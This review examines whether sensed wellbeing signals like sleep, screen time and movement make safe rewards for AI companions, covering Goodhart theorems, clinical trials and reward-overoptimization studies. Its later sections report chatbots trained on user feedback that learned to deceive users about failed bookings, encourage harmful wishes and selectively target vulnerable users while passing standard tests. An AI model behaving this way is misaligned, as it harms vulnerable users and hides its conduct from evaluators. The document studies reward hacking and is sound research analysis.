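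Some of the theorem's assumptions fit sensed wellbeing quite well. People's time is limited, and a phone misses things they care about. But parts of wellbeing often support each other. For example, someone who sleeps better may also be better company. A companion also has limited power to optimize a user's life, since the user can ignore it. The theorem is therefore a better guide to the effects of sustained optimization than to what happens in the first few months.

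Adding sensors for friendship and purpose would not guarantee safety either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model and finds conditions under which a proxy can lead to catastrophe even though it includes everything people care about.

### Extreme scores

If each extra hour of sleep lowers the predicted depression score by 0.8 points, a user with a score of 9 who goes from 7 hours to 11 improves to 5.8. A straight line may fit well between 6 and 8 hours, where most of the training data lies, but it also counts oversleeping by depressed users as improvement. The developer can easily stop giving credit beyond 8 hours, but it is harder to set limits for relations nobody has thought about, and optimization tends to find those.

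Some measures also have very long tails. Suppose the developer adds distance travelled as a predictor and subtracts 0.02 points for each kilometre of average daily travel. One flight of 7,000 km raises the two-week average by 500 km a day and improves the predicted score by 10 points. Persuading one user in a hundred to book such a flight improves the average predicted score by 0.1 without changing anything for the other 99.

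*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies whether penalizing distance from the original model prevents this. The penalty is based on the KL divergence, the standard measure of that distance, which compares the probabilities of outcomes under the new and original models. It is low if the new model rarely behaves differently from the original.

Suppose a conversation that improves the signal by 1,000 happens once in a million times under the original model, and training raises this to once in a thousand. The average reward rises by about 1, but the KL divergence is only about 0.006. If the rewards followed a standard normal distribution, raising the average by 1 would require a divergence of at least 0.5.

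In the theorems, an error is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. If the error in the reward is heavy-tailed and the true benefit is not, some policies (rules for choosing the companion's behaviour) achieve an arbitrarily high reward while diverging very little from the original model and providing no more benefit than it does. If both are light-tailed and independent, and the benefit has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes the true benefit grow without limit.

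*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the correlation between a goal and its measure as selection gets stronger. It calls Goodhart's law weak when further optimization is useless and strong when it is harmful, and shows that the tail of the error distribution determines which version applies.

A developer can avoid the flight problem by capping the predicted PHQ-8 score between 0 and 24, which leaves no heavy tail. Independence is much less plausible, because chatting affects both mood and screen time, and going out may affect both mood and location.

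Kwa and colleagues give an example of how much this matters. The true effect W follows a standard normal distribution. The error has a mean of zero at every level of W, but only actions with a W between −1 and 1 have any error, with a variance of 4. Actions that are very good or very bad for people are therefore measured perfectly. Mild selection works, since actions with a signal S of at least 1 (the top 37%) have an average W of 0.74. Among actions with S of at least 3 (the top 5%), the average falls to 0.34, because most of them are mediocre actions with large positive errors. With even stricter selection, the average rises again and approaches 1 (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0), whereas it would grow without bound if the error were independent of W.

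This matters for companions because harder selection can do less good even when errors are unbiased or the score is capped. Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models that score text and found that their rewards mostly looked light-tailed. Other researchers have still seen quality fall when they trained language models hard against such rewards, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this happens because error and benefit are not independent.

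### When the companion changes the people it scores

A developer could respond by regularly retraining the signal on new questionnaires. This creates a loop, because the signal shapes the companion's behaviour, the companion changes its users, and their data shapes the next version of the signal. *Performative Prediction* (2020) provides a theory for models whose use changes the data they predict.

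Suppose that time away from home has a weight of 0.3 points per hour before launch. The larger the weight, the harder the companion pushes people to go out. As depressed users start going out too, time away becomes a weaker sign of feeling well. A simple version is

next weight = 0.3 − k × current weight

where k measures how strongly the companion changes the relation. If k is 0.5, the weight goes from 0.3 to 0.15, then 0.225, and settles at 0.2. If k is 1, it alternates between 0.3 and 0 forever, so users get constant encouragement to go out one month and none the next.

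According to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), standard proofs that retraining stabilizes require the data to respond only weakly to the model, relative to how sharply prediction error rises as the model's parameters move away from their best values. Whether a companion meets this condition depends on how persuasive it is. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of learning algorithms reaches stability no matter how the data responds to the model, so a developer may be able to keep a companion's model from swinging indefinitely.

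But stability only means that retraining the model on the data it helped produce gives the same model again. At a weight of 0.2, the developer's checks would all look fine, even if another signal would predict better or going out didn't improve anyone's mood. A later overview, *Performative Prediction* (2023), compares stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected at a stable point never contradicts the model. If the companion also influences how users fill in the questionnaire, retraining will build that influence into the signal.

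### When mild optimization is safe

Other results are positive, and most of them support restrained optimization. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that even when we can communicate only a little about what we want, some proxy exists that produces an improvement, as long as the optimizer's abilities are sufficiently limited. This result, which the paper calls Goldilocks' law, doesn't show that a sleep and movement score is such a proxy.

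Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer more practical conditions. If the companion leaves everything the proxy omits unchanged, and the proxy correctly values what it includes, then any gain in the proxy is a gain in wellbeing. A companion could hardly meet the first condition, since an extra hour at the gym takes an hour from something else, which the proxy may not measure.

Their other approach is to update the proxy as circumstances change. At each step, the designer includes the parts of wellbeing that would raise overall wellbeing most for a given use of resources. Small improvements in the proxy then improve wellbeing, provided the optimizer doesn't waste resources. In the table, this justifies improving sleep and activity from 3 to 5. At that point all four parts matter equally, and the designer has to stop or choose a different target. The designer can only know that this point has been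 reached by finding out how the user's friendships are going, which the sensors don't record.

The result that comes closest to a companion developer's situation is in Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), *Correlated Proxies*. They start with a reference policy, which could be the companion's behaviour before training on the signal. They assume that the proxy has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under this policy. If the new policy never does anything the reference policy would never do, then

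wellbeing gain ≥ (1/r) × [signal gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

with both gains in standard deviations under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy departs from the reference. It rises steeply when the new policy often does things that used to be rare.

We can apply this to the earlier model, with a correlation of 0.5, to see how mild the optimization has to be. The companion now draws a few random actions and picks the one with the best score.

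| Number of actions to choose from | Signal gain | Guaranteed wellbeing gain | Average gain if W and G are normal and independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 1.27 | −0.08 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 2.51 | −7.1 | 1.25 |

The third column is very cautious because it covers every possible relation between signal and wellbeing with that correlation, including the worst ones. A negative number means that the theorem cannot rule out harm, not that harm is likely. The guarantee disappears once the companion chooses among six actions. A guarantee for a choice between two actions requires a correlation of at least 0.21. With a correlation of 0.14, a developer could still get a guarantee by making high-scoring actions only slightly more common, but the guaranteed gain would be tiny.

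Developers usually apply this penalty to changes in the probability of each reply. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend applying it to changes in how often each combination of situation and action occurs, because small changes in behaviour can add up. One of their tests uses simulated diabetes patients and a proxy that puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The other test in this table trains a chatbot on single replies, for which the two approaches are equivalent.

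| Training | True reward, diabetes (thousands) | True reward, chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Usual KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −47.6 | 16.94 |

With the usual penalty, a policy can give slightly less insulin each time until blood sugar is far outside the healthy range. A companion might similarly change each reply very little and still change how its user lives over a year. The reported results somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report the penalty strength that achieved the highest true reward, which a developer who has only the proxy cannot identify.

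Sensed wellbeing only partly meets the theorem's assumptions. A developer can choose a reference policy and limit departures from it, but cannot observe most of the situations in a user's life, so any estimate of χ² will be incomplete. The correlation has to hold for the rewards the companion would receive, so checking it requires collecting self-reports while the reference policy is running. An average correlation could also hide groups for whom the relation is reversed, and the theorem's guarantee applies to the average, not to each user. The guarantee is also relative to the reference companion, so if that companion already leaves its users lonelier than they would be without it, a new policy can satisfy the guarantee and still leave them lonelier.

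## Trials that change the sensed behaviour

Randomized trials can test whether changing a sensed behaviour improves wellbeing, because they randomly assign people to change the behaviour or carry on as before. Most trials report a standardized effect, which is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation of people's scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

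### Sleep

Sleep has the strongest evidence. Scott, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Improving sleep quality leads to better mental health*, pooled 65 trials with 8,608 participants. About three quarters of the treatments were cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia, a structured programme that changes people's habits and beliefs about sleep. The treated groups scored 0.63 standard deviations lower on depression than the comparison groups (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.84).

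That figure is probably too high as a forecast for a companion. Scott and colleagues included only trials in which the treatment significantly improved sleep. This makes sense for testing whether better sleep helps, but a companion will often try to improve someone's sleep and fail. In 31 comparisons where sleep did not improve significantly, the effect on overall mental health was only 0.12, compared with 0.53 in the main analysis, or 0.35 after a correction for missing studies. At follow-ups of six months or more, the effect on mental health was 0.18, and the improvement in sleep had shrunk too. The PHQ-9 also has a question about sleep, so curing someone's insomnia lowers their score even if nothing else changes.

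The trials that improved sleep more also improved mental health more, and the treatments that failed to improve sleep did little for mental health. I think this is good evidence that improving sleep improves mental health, although a treatment can also improve sleep and depression separately, as *Effects of Mental Health Interventions on Depressive Symptoms, Anxiety, and Sleep Quality* points out.

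These trials are hard to apply to phone sensing because they measured self-reported sleep quality, such as how easily people fell asleep and how refreshed they felt, while phones mostly estimate how long people sleep. Dividing the trials' effect on depression by their effect on sleep puts them on roughly the same scale as the correlations. The treatments improved sleep quality by 1.07 standard deviations, so depression fell by about 0.59 standard deviations for each standard deviation of better sleep. Terhorst, Messner and colleagues found a similar correlation, −0.50, between self-rated sleep quality and depression. For sleep duration, Sun and colleagues found correlations close to zero, both between people and within a person.

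Some insomnia treatments limit time in bed to make sleep less broken. The hypothetical companion described earlier, which earns a reward when its user sleeps longer, could lose reward for recommending one of them.

### Phone use

In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) recruited 467 iPhone users in the United States and Canada. An app blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks, but they could still call, text and go online on a computer. One group started immediately, and the other waited two weeks and served as the control during that time.

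| | Blocked: before | Blocked: after | Waiting: before | Waiting: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen time, minutes per day | 314 | 161 | 336 | 322 |
| Wellbeing (1 to 7) | 4.65 | 5.05 | 4.45 | 4.54 |
| Mental health (1 to 7) | 4.58 | 5.22 | 4.45 | 4.49 |

The wellbeing score combines life satisfaction with positive and negative affect, so the result covers more than symptoms. The blocked group gained 0.31 points more in wellbeing and 0.60 more in mental health than the waiting group. By a rough calculation, these are standardized effects of about 0.26 and 0.39.

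Castelo and colleagues report larger effects, 0.45 and 0.56, and compare the improvement in depression with that from antidepressants. But they calculated these effects from before-and-after comparisons, dividing by the standard deviation of people's changes instead of the standard deviation of their scores. Antidepressant trials usually subtract the improvement on a placebo, so the comparison favours their intervention.

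They also report that 91% of participants improved on at least one of three outcomes: wellbeing, mental health and attention. In the waiting group, about half improved on each outcome without any intervention. If the outcomes were independent, about 86% of that group would have improved on at least one.

All the participants knew what the trial was about, and 83% were motivated to use their phones less, but only 119 of the 467 kept the block on for at least ten of the 14 days. Compliance is likely to be lower when a companion nags reluctant users.

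*Smartphone screen time reduction improves mental health*, by Pieh, Humer and colleagues (2025), describes a smaller trial of 111 healthy students in Austria. The intervention group tried to limit smartphone use to two hours a day for three weeks and averaged 129 minutes, compared with 264 in the control group. At the end of the three weeks, their PHQ-9 scores were 2.1 points lower than the control group's (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.4), and they reported better sleep, less stress and higher wellbeing. By the second week after the intervention, the two groups' screen time no longer differed.

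This is about 0.9 PHQ-9 points per hour of screen time, more than the 0.6 I invented for the hypothetical companion. Depression fell by about 0.5 standard deviations for each standard deviation reduction in screen time. The corresponding correlations from Sun and colleagues were only 0.02 between people and 0.06 within a person.

Participants' expectations probably explain some of the gap, since they knew they had given up their phones. The volunteers were also fairly heavy users. In ordinary life, heavy phone use can have good causes, such as having friends who live far away, and this would weaken the correlation.

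For social media, the results of trials and observational studies are closer together. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) pooled ten randomized trials with 1,491 participants and found an effect on depression of 0.25 after adjusting for publication bias. The observational reviews it cites found correlations of 0.11 to 0.17. These figures roughly agree if the trials cut social media use by one or two standard deviations.

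Larger cuts in phone use are not always better. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes an earlier German trial that assigned people to give up their phones for a week, use them for an hour less each day or carry on as usual. Both interventions raised life satisfaction and reduced depression, but after four months the benefits were larger and more stable in the group that had only cut down. A signal with a fixed penalty per hour of screen time would be highest for people who gave up their phones completely.

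### When the sensors and the answers disagree

Some of these studies also collected sensor data, so we can check whether a wellbeing signal would have detected the improvement. In the Austrian trial, the intervention group wore fitness trackers. Their moderate to vigorous activity averaged 44 minutes a day beforehand and 43, 48 and 44 minutes in the three weeks of reduced phone use, so a signal based on activity would have missed the improvement in depression.

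Dale, Haider and colleagues (2025) analysed overnight heart readings from 45 participants in the same trial in *The influence of smartphone reduction on heart rate variability*. Heart rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, fell while participants were cutting down on smartphone use. Researchers often treat such a drop as a sign of stress, yet self-reported stress in the trial had improved. Dale and colleagues suggest that participants were experiencing something like withdrawal, since those with stronger cravings had lower variability. However, this was a before-and-after comparison, so exams or winter colds could also explain the drop.

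In *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* (Calvert, Cipriani and colleagues, 2025), 295 young adults chose to cut down on social media for a week. Their average use fell from 1.9 hours a day to 0.5, and their depression scores fell by 24.8%. But their phones recorded slightly more time at home and slightly more total screen time. The hypothetical companion would have treated both changes as signs of worse wellbeing. The study had no randomized control group, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

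Alternatively, the sensor readings may have been accurate, and people may have reported feeling better because they expected to. *Effects of limiting digital screen use on well-being, mood, and biomarkers* reports a trial with 164 adults in 89 families, some of whom cut their recreational screen use to under three hours a week. Self-reported wellbeing and mood improved relative to the control group, but stress hormones in saliva did not. However, participants in the internet-blocking trial also did better on a computerized attention test, where scores are harder to raise through optimism alone.

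I don't think the existing trials can settle this. *Effects of reducing screen media use on mental health, sleep, physical activity* (Schmidt-Persson, Gejl and colleagues, 2026) is a plan for a randomized trial with groups of young friends that will measure both mental health and heart rate variability. A control group would help separate the effects of using screens less from seasonal effects.

### Exercise, going out and company

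Exercise is an established treatment for depression, but the many randomized trials supporting it usually test planned sessions, often with an instructor or a group. They don't establish the effect of walking an extra thousand steps a day. The sleep review by Scott and colleagues includes four comparisons of programmes based on yoga, tai chi or walking, with an average effect on mental health of 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.85). The review kept only programmes that improved sleep, so this average can't be applied to exercise in general.

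The matching within-person correlation from Sun and colleagues, between daily steps and depression, was only −0.14. Even if the relation were entirely causal, raising someone's steps by one standard deviation would lower their depression by 0.14 standard deviations. An exercise class may lower depression more because it also offers company, a routine and a sense of achievement. An AI companion that sends its user on solitary walks might match the step count without providing any of these.

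*Engaging in physical activity instead of (over)using the smartphone* compares using the phone for an hour less each day with adding half an hour of physical activity. Over 14 days, cutting phone use improved mental health more. Doing both seemed to ease the unpleasant early phase of cutting down.

The closest treatment to encouraging people to go out is behavioural activation, in which a therapist helps a depressed person plan activities they enjoy or find worthwhile. It is another well-tested treatment for depression, but it doesn't test the correlations of −0.25 for distance travelled and 0.10 for time at home. One person might plan to phone a sister every Sunday and another to repair a bicycle in the kitchen, and neither activity would register as time away from home. The therapy therefore supports helping people find worthwhile things to do, but gives little reason for a companion to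 reward distance travelled.

Increasing social contact may also improve wellbeing. In the internet-blocking trial, people reported spending more time offline, including time with others, and felt more socially connected. These changes statistically accounted for part of the improvement in wellbeing. But the trial did not randomize social contact itself, and people who feel better may see their friends more. It also relied on self-reported time use, so it does not show that a phone could detect the kind of contact that helps.

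Location entropy may never have been tested in this way. To raise Anna's entropy without changing anything else, researchers would have to ask her to divide her hours more evenly among the places she already visits, and it is not obvious why this would cheer her up. Calvert and colleagues recorded entropy, but they asked people to change their use of social media, not their movements.

### Randomizing every prompt

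An AI companion makes many small decisions over time, such as whether to suggest a walk now or wait until evening. A just-in-time adaptive intervention is a system that uses current data to time its help. Researchers often test the parts of such a system in a micro-randomized trial.

A micro-randomized trial randomizes each person every time the system could act, rather than just once as in an ordinary trial. Suppose 40 people use an app for six weeks, and the app has five chances a day to suggest a walk. Each time, the software in effect tosses a coin to decide whether to send one, and the phone counts steps for the next 30 minutes. This produces 8,400 randomized decisions. If people average 290 steps after a suggestion and 250 without one, the suggestion adds 40 steps, because only chance determined when suggestions were sent. The researchers can also check whether the effect is weaker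 on rainy days or fades over the six weeks.

The method is an efficient way to answer a narrow question. Someone who walks at 3 p.m. because of a prompt might skip their usual 5 p.m. walk, so their total steps for the day could stay the same. Even a lasting increase in steps would not show that the person felt better.

*Evaluating time-varying treatment effects in hybrid SMART-MRT designs* (2026) cites two well-known trials, HeartSteps, which suggests physical activity, and Sense2Stop, which uses wearable sensors to time stress-management prompts for people trying not to smoke. According to a meta-analysis cited in *PULSE* (2026), just-in-time interventions have small average benefits for mental health, but results differ widely between studies and there are concerns about bias. *PULSE* describes a language model agent that uses phone data and optional diary entries to estimate when cancer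 survivors want help with their emotions and are free to receive it. The paper notes that accurate predictions do not establish that acting on them helps.

A micro-randomized trial of an early version of StayWell, a programme that texts people mental health tips, found no sign that the content of the messages affected mood. Daily mood ratings rose for two or three weeks and then held steady, whichever type of tip people received and even if they received none.

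### Systems that learn which prompt to send

A learning system sends more of whatever seems to work. In *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025) tested a later version of StayWell with 1,121 American adults over 60 days. Everyone received a daily text asking them to rate their mood from 1 to 9. In the adaptive group, an algorithm chose the type of tip and the time of day predicted to produce the highest rating.

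| Group | Tips | Fall in PHQ-8 | Fall in anxiety score | Mood questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Chosen by the algorithm | 3.14 | 2.94 | 74% |
| Random | Chosen at random | 2.50 | 2.10 | 76% |
| Control | None | 2.66 | 2.18 | 81% |

The adaptive group improved most, but the differences between groups could be due to chance (P = 0.23 for depression and 0.053 for anxiety). That group also started with slightly higher scores, which left more room for improvement. Among people who began with PHQ-8 scores below 10, the adaptive group improved by 1.2 points more than the random group, but the researchers looked at this subgroup only after the main result was negative.

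Arévalo Avalos and colleagues suggest that the algorithm had too little data, since it learned about each person only from that person's own ratings. With six types of tip, three times of day and the option of sending nothing, 60 days allow about three tries per option. I suspect a more basic problem. Random tips did no better than no tips, so the tips may have had too little effect on mood for the choice among them to matter.

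StayWell's reward was self-reported mood, which is closer to wellbeing than anything a phone senses, and the trial measured depression and anxiety with separate questionnaires. Depression scores in the adaptive group fell by 27%, which could be mistaken for a success without the other two groups for comparison. The scores may have fallen because rating one's mood every day helps, or because people joined when they felt unusually low and then recovered.

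Most other learning systems reward behaviour. The algorithm in *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019), for example, optimizes physical activity, which a wearable can sense. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues cite evidence that such algorithms can improve physical activity and medication adherence. But *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) stresses that rewards in this field are often short-term behavioural proxies, and that whether optimizing them improves lasting health is a separate question.

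Oralytics, an app that encourages people to brush their teeth, has nothing to do with mood but is a good example of careful reward design. Trella, Zhang and colleagues, in *Reward Design for an Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, planned to use data from sensors that record brushing time and pressure. The reward is

reward = min(brushing time − time pressing too hard, 180 seconds) − cost of messaging

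The 180-second limit keeps the algorithm from being rewarded for encouraging people to brush for too long. The messaging penalty applies when someone has recently received messages at more than about 80% of the available times, or more than about 50% if they already brush well. The team judged the algorithm by brushing quality without the messaging penalty. Brushing quality is still a sensed behaviour and does not measure dental disease.

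### Benefits that arrive late

Oralytics includes a penalty for sending messages because it uses a contextual bandit, a simple learning algorithm that picks the action with the highest expected immediate reward in the current situation. The algorithm doesn't account for how today's message affects the user next month. If each message prompted a little extra brushing but also made the user slightly more likely to ignore the app, a bandit without the penalty would keep sending messages.

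More complex algorithms can plan ahead, but Trella and colleagues expected to have too little data to train one. Instead, they used expert judgement and simulations to set a penalty for sending messages. Their earlier brushing data came from people who had received no messages, so it contained no information about how quickly messages become annoying. The penalty accounts only for delayed harm, so a message whose benefits arrive late would receive no extra reward.

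Wang and Yang (2026), in *Exploring Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Transitions*, used a contextual bandit to choose journaling prompts from clinical care and everyday wellness support for 38 people over four weeks. The reward was sustained journaling, not mood. Many benefits of the learned sequences appeared only after the interventions had ended. People who engaged most with the learned sequences became more engaged over time, while those who engaged most with a constant intervention tended to burn out and drop out.

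The study was small and exploratory, and its comparison of highly engaged people was not randomized. The study provides better evidence that timing can mislead a learning system than that journaling prompts improve wellbeing.

To see how a delay affects a short-term reward, suppose a companion can offer two programmes and its reward is the improvement in the signal over two weeks. Light daily chats improve the signal by 1 point in the first two weeks and no further after that. Four weeks of demanding journaling don't change the signal at first, but improve it by 3 points in the two weeks after the programme ends.

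| | Weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–4 | Weeks 5–6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily chats throughout | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Journaling, then nothing | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Journaling, then daily chats | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Journaling does three times as much good, but it earns no reward while it is running. In the last row, the companion switches to daily chats in week 5, just as the benefits of journaling arrive. A bandit would credit the chats with all 4 points and offer them to more people. Adding users would not fix this, because the algorithm would make the same mistake with each of them.

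A companion that never stops prompting will also be unable to observe any benefits that appear only when the prompts stop, so its data will not show that it should have stopped. Wang and Yang ask whether systems like theirs should include deliberate breaks. Testing this would be awkward for a developer who also earns money from daily use.

The benefits of better sleep were much smaller after six months than in the earlier follow-ups, so a reward calculated after two weeks would overstate a sleep programme's lasting value.

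Waiting longer before calculating the reward could help, but it slows learning. A companion that uses two-week periods gets 26 rewards per user in a year, while one that waits three months gets four, each affected by everything else that happened in those months. Developers could instead randomize whole programmes lasting several weeks, include periods with no prompts, and ask people how they feel at the end and some months later.

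## Experiments that train AI models on users' reactions

StayWell's algorithm could only choose among ready-made tips, but a companion built on a language model writes its own replies, so training can change everything it says. Researchers have trained conversational models on laughter, facial expressions, thumbs-up ratings and simulated emotions, but no published experiment appears to use phone or wearable data as the reward. Chatbots that do receive sensor data use it as background information for the conversation, not as a reward. *Designing Mobile and Wearable Sensor-Fused Conversational Agents for Health and Wellbeing* (Lee, Fonseca and Akhtar, 2026), for example, describes a tutorial on building chatbots that use wearable data to make their advice more personal.

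### Laughter and cheerfulness as rewards

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues put more than 40 chatbots online and collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and bot replies. They trained new chatbots on these records. The reward combined positive sentiment in the user's messages, the length of the conversation, the number of words the user typed, laughter (a count of "ha"s), similarity between the user's and the bot's messages, and whether the bot asked questions.

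One bot, trained without a penalty for drifting away from the original language model, exploited its ability to ask questions regardless of what the user did. It learned to ask a question in every turn and to make every message as long as possible, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?". Bots trained with the penalty stayed readable and became more polite and cheerful.

But the penalty did not fix the reward. A follow-up paper, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), trained bots on 45,179 pairs of messages and had 80 crowd workers rate them. The second column of the table shows how much laughter, positive sentiment and similar reactions each bot drew from these workers, in standard deviations from the average.

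| Chatbot | Positive reactions | Quality (1 to 7) | Total of five ratings (5 to 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no reinforcement learning | −0.04 | 2.65 | 16.0 |
| No drift penalty | 0.01 | 1.30 | 8.7 |
| Drift penalty, first version | 0.10 | 2.23 | 12.2 |
| Drift penalty, second version | 0.25 | 1.98 | 11.3 |

The bot in the last row drew the most positive reactions, but people rated it clearly below the original. Its empathy rating also fell, from 3.1 to 2.4. The trained bots repeated themselves more. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the bots had too little data and kept returning to the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards.

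These were small neural networks that already wrote badly, so a modern language model might not become as repetitive. The researchers also did not measure whether anyone felt better after chatting. Even so, the result is a warning for anyone who uses correlations to choose a reward. Jaques and colleagues had picked these signals because they were higher after upvoted replies than after downvoted ones. A sensed wellbeing signal that correlates with questionnaire scores has passed roughly the same kind of test.

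### The curve of overoptimization

Those experiments compared chatbots before and after training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, OpenAI researchers measured changes during optimization. Asking people to judge every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimized a language model against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's scores for the language model's answers.

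Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. With best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, the gold score followed

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

With reinforcement learning it followed

gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α is how quickly optimization improves the answers at first, and β is how quickly the benefit wears off. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

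Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so we can calculate the gain for any number of answers. Picking the best of 10 improves the gold score by 0.83. The gain peaks at 1.00 with about 148 answers and falls to 0.81 at 10,000. The developer would generate a thousand times as many answers as with 10 and get a slightly smaller gain, even though the reward kept rising.

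The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

In the earlier example of a companion choosing among 100 actions, errors were normally distributed and independent of the true benefit, so stronger selection never did harm on average. The gold score fell in these experiments, so such errors cannot be the whole explanation.

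Larger reward models and more data led to higher scores from the gold model. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing, even though the gold model labelled every pair consistently. A two-week change in a sensed score is a much noisier label, so a companion's reward model would probably need far more data.

A drift penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, although OpenAI's researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. They could see where to stop because they had a gold score, which a companion developer would not have.

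### Faces and voices

*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) describes the experiment closest to using a sensed reward. It used recorded video calls between people who afterwards rated how positive or negative they had felt during the conversation. Software extracted the listener's pitch, gaze, nods, smiles and facial emotions. A language model then read the transcript with these details and divided the listener's overall rating among the things the other person had said.

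The researchers used the results to train a reward model, then used that model to train a LLaMA-2 chatbot. They also tried rewarding facial expressions alone. Crowd workers compared the chatbots' replies, and the table shows what percentage of the time they credited a chatbot with each quality.

| Source of the reward | Positive, everyday talk | Would talk to again, everyday talk | Positive, emotional support | Would talk to again, emotional support |
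|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22 | 16 | 17 | 17 |
| Facial expression alone | 13 | 9 | 22 | 18 |
| Listener's rating and transcript | 25 | 20 | 35 | 31 |
| Listener's rating, transcript, face and voice | 23 | 21 | 36 | 40 |

Rewarding facial expressions alone made the chatbot less appealing in everyday conversation and helped only a little in emotional support. Most of the improvement came from rewards based on what listeners said they had felt. Adding face and voice data made little difference in everyday conversation but may have helped in emotional support. This suggests using sensor data to supplement people's reports of how they feel, by helping to identify which parts of a conversation contributed to those feelings.

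That would be harder with sleep or movement, which respond much more slowly than facial expressions. The experiment also had only one training run per method, and the workers judged replies in other people's conversations, so it did not measure anyone's wellbeing. In emotional support, the share of replies judged sensible fell from 92% for the original model to 77% for the model in the last row.

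### Users who reward bad advice

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested what happens when a chatbot is trained on feedback from users, some of whom approve of harmful replies. In each round, the chatbot talked to users played by language models, they gave a thumbs up or down, and the training algorithm made the approved replies more likely. The chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all cases.

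| Situation | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning an error that the user could not see | To claim the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice about a harmful action | A good experience after the user did it | To leave out the risks |
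| Politics | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Most people would probably not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers reran the therapy conversations with a mixed population. Most simulated users gave sensible feedback, and a minority were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to identify them from the information it had about them. It encouraged their harmful wishes and behaved properly with everyone else. Among a million users, 20,000 would be vulnerable, but the average rating would still look excellent.

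A sensed reward removes the incentive to win approval, so flattery alone would not increase the reward. But training could still teach the companion to target users whose scores are easiest to change. Suppose a lonely user spends an hour every evening on a video call with her sister and usually does what the companion suggests. If it persuades her to give up the calls, her daily screen time would fall by an hour and her predicted PHQ-8 score would improve by, say, 0.6 points. More independent users would ignore such advice, so the companion would learn not to give it to them.

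Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. One was to mix ordinary safety data into every round of training, which did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total.

The other was to have a second language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere, and in the booking task the chatbot switched from lying to subtly discouraging users from travelling. A filter can only remove conversations it classifies as harmful, and advice to put the phone away in the evening would look healthy.

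Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the harmful behavior. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original model. Safety training improved some harmful chatbots' scores on these tests without making them much safer. When the researchers had a chatbot write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user.

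The researchers demonstrated that training can find a small group of vulnerable users if one exists. The experiment cannot establish how common such users are, because the researchers wrote the vulnerability into the simulation. They also acknowledge that the setup for advice about harmful actions was unrealistic. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, and training on longer ones was too unstable to show whether manipulation builds up over time.

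### Later experiments on feedback

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) argues that a model's behaviour can deteriorate gradually even when the training process is benign. Its simulated users accept refusals and give encouraging feedback or harmless preferences about style, rather than rewarding bad behaviour. If so, screening out manipulable users would not be enough to prevent this deterioration.

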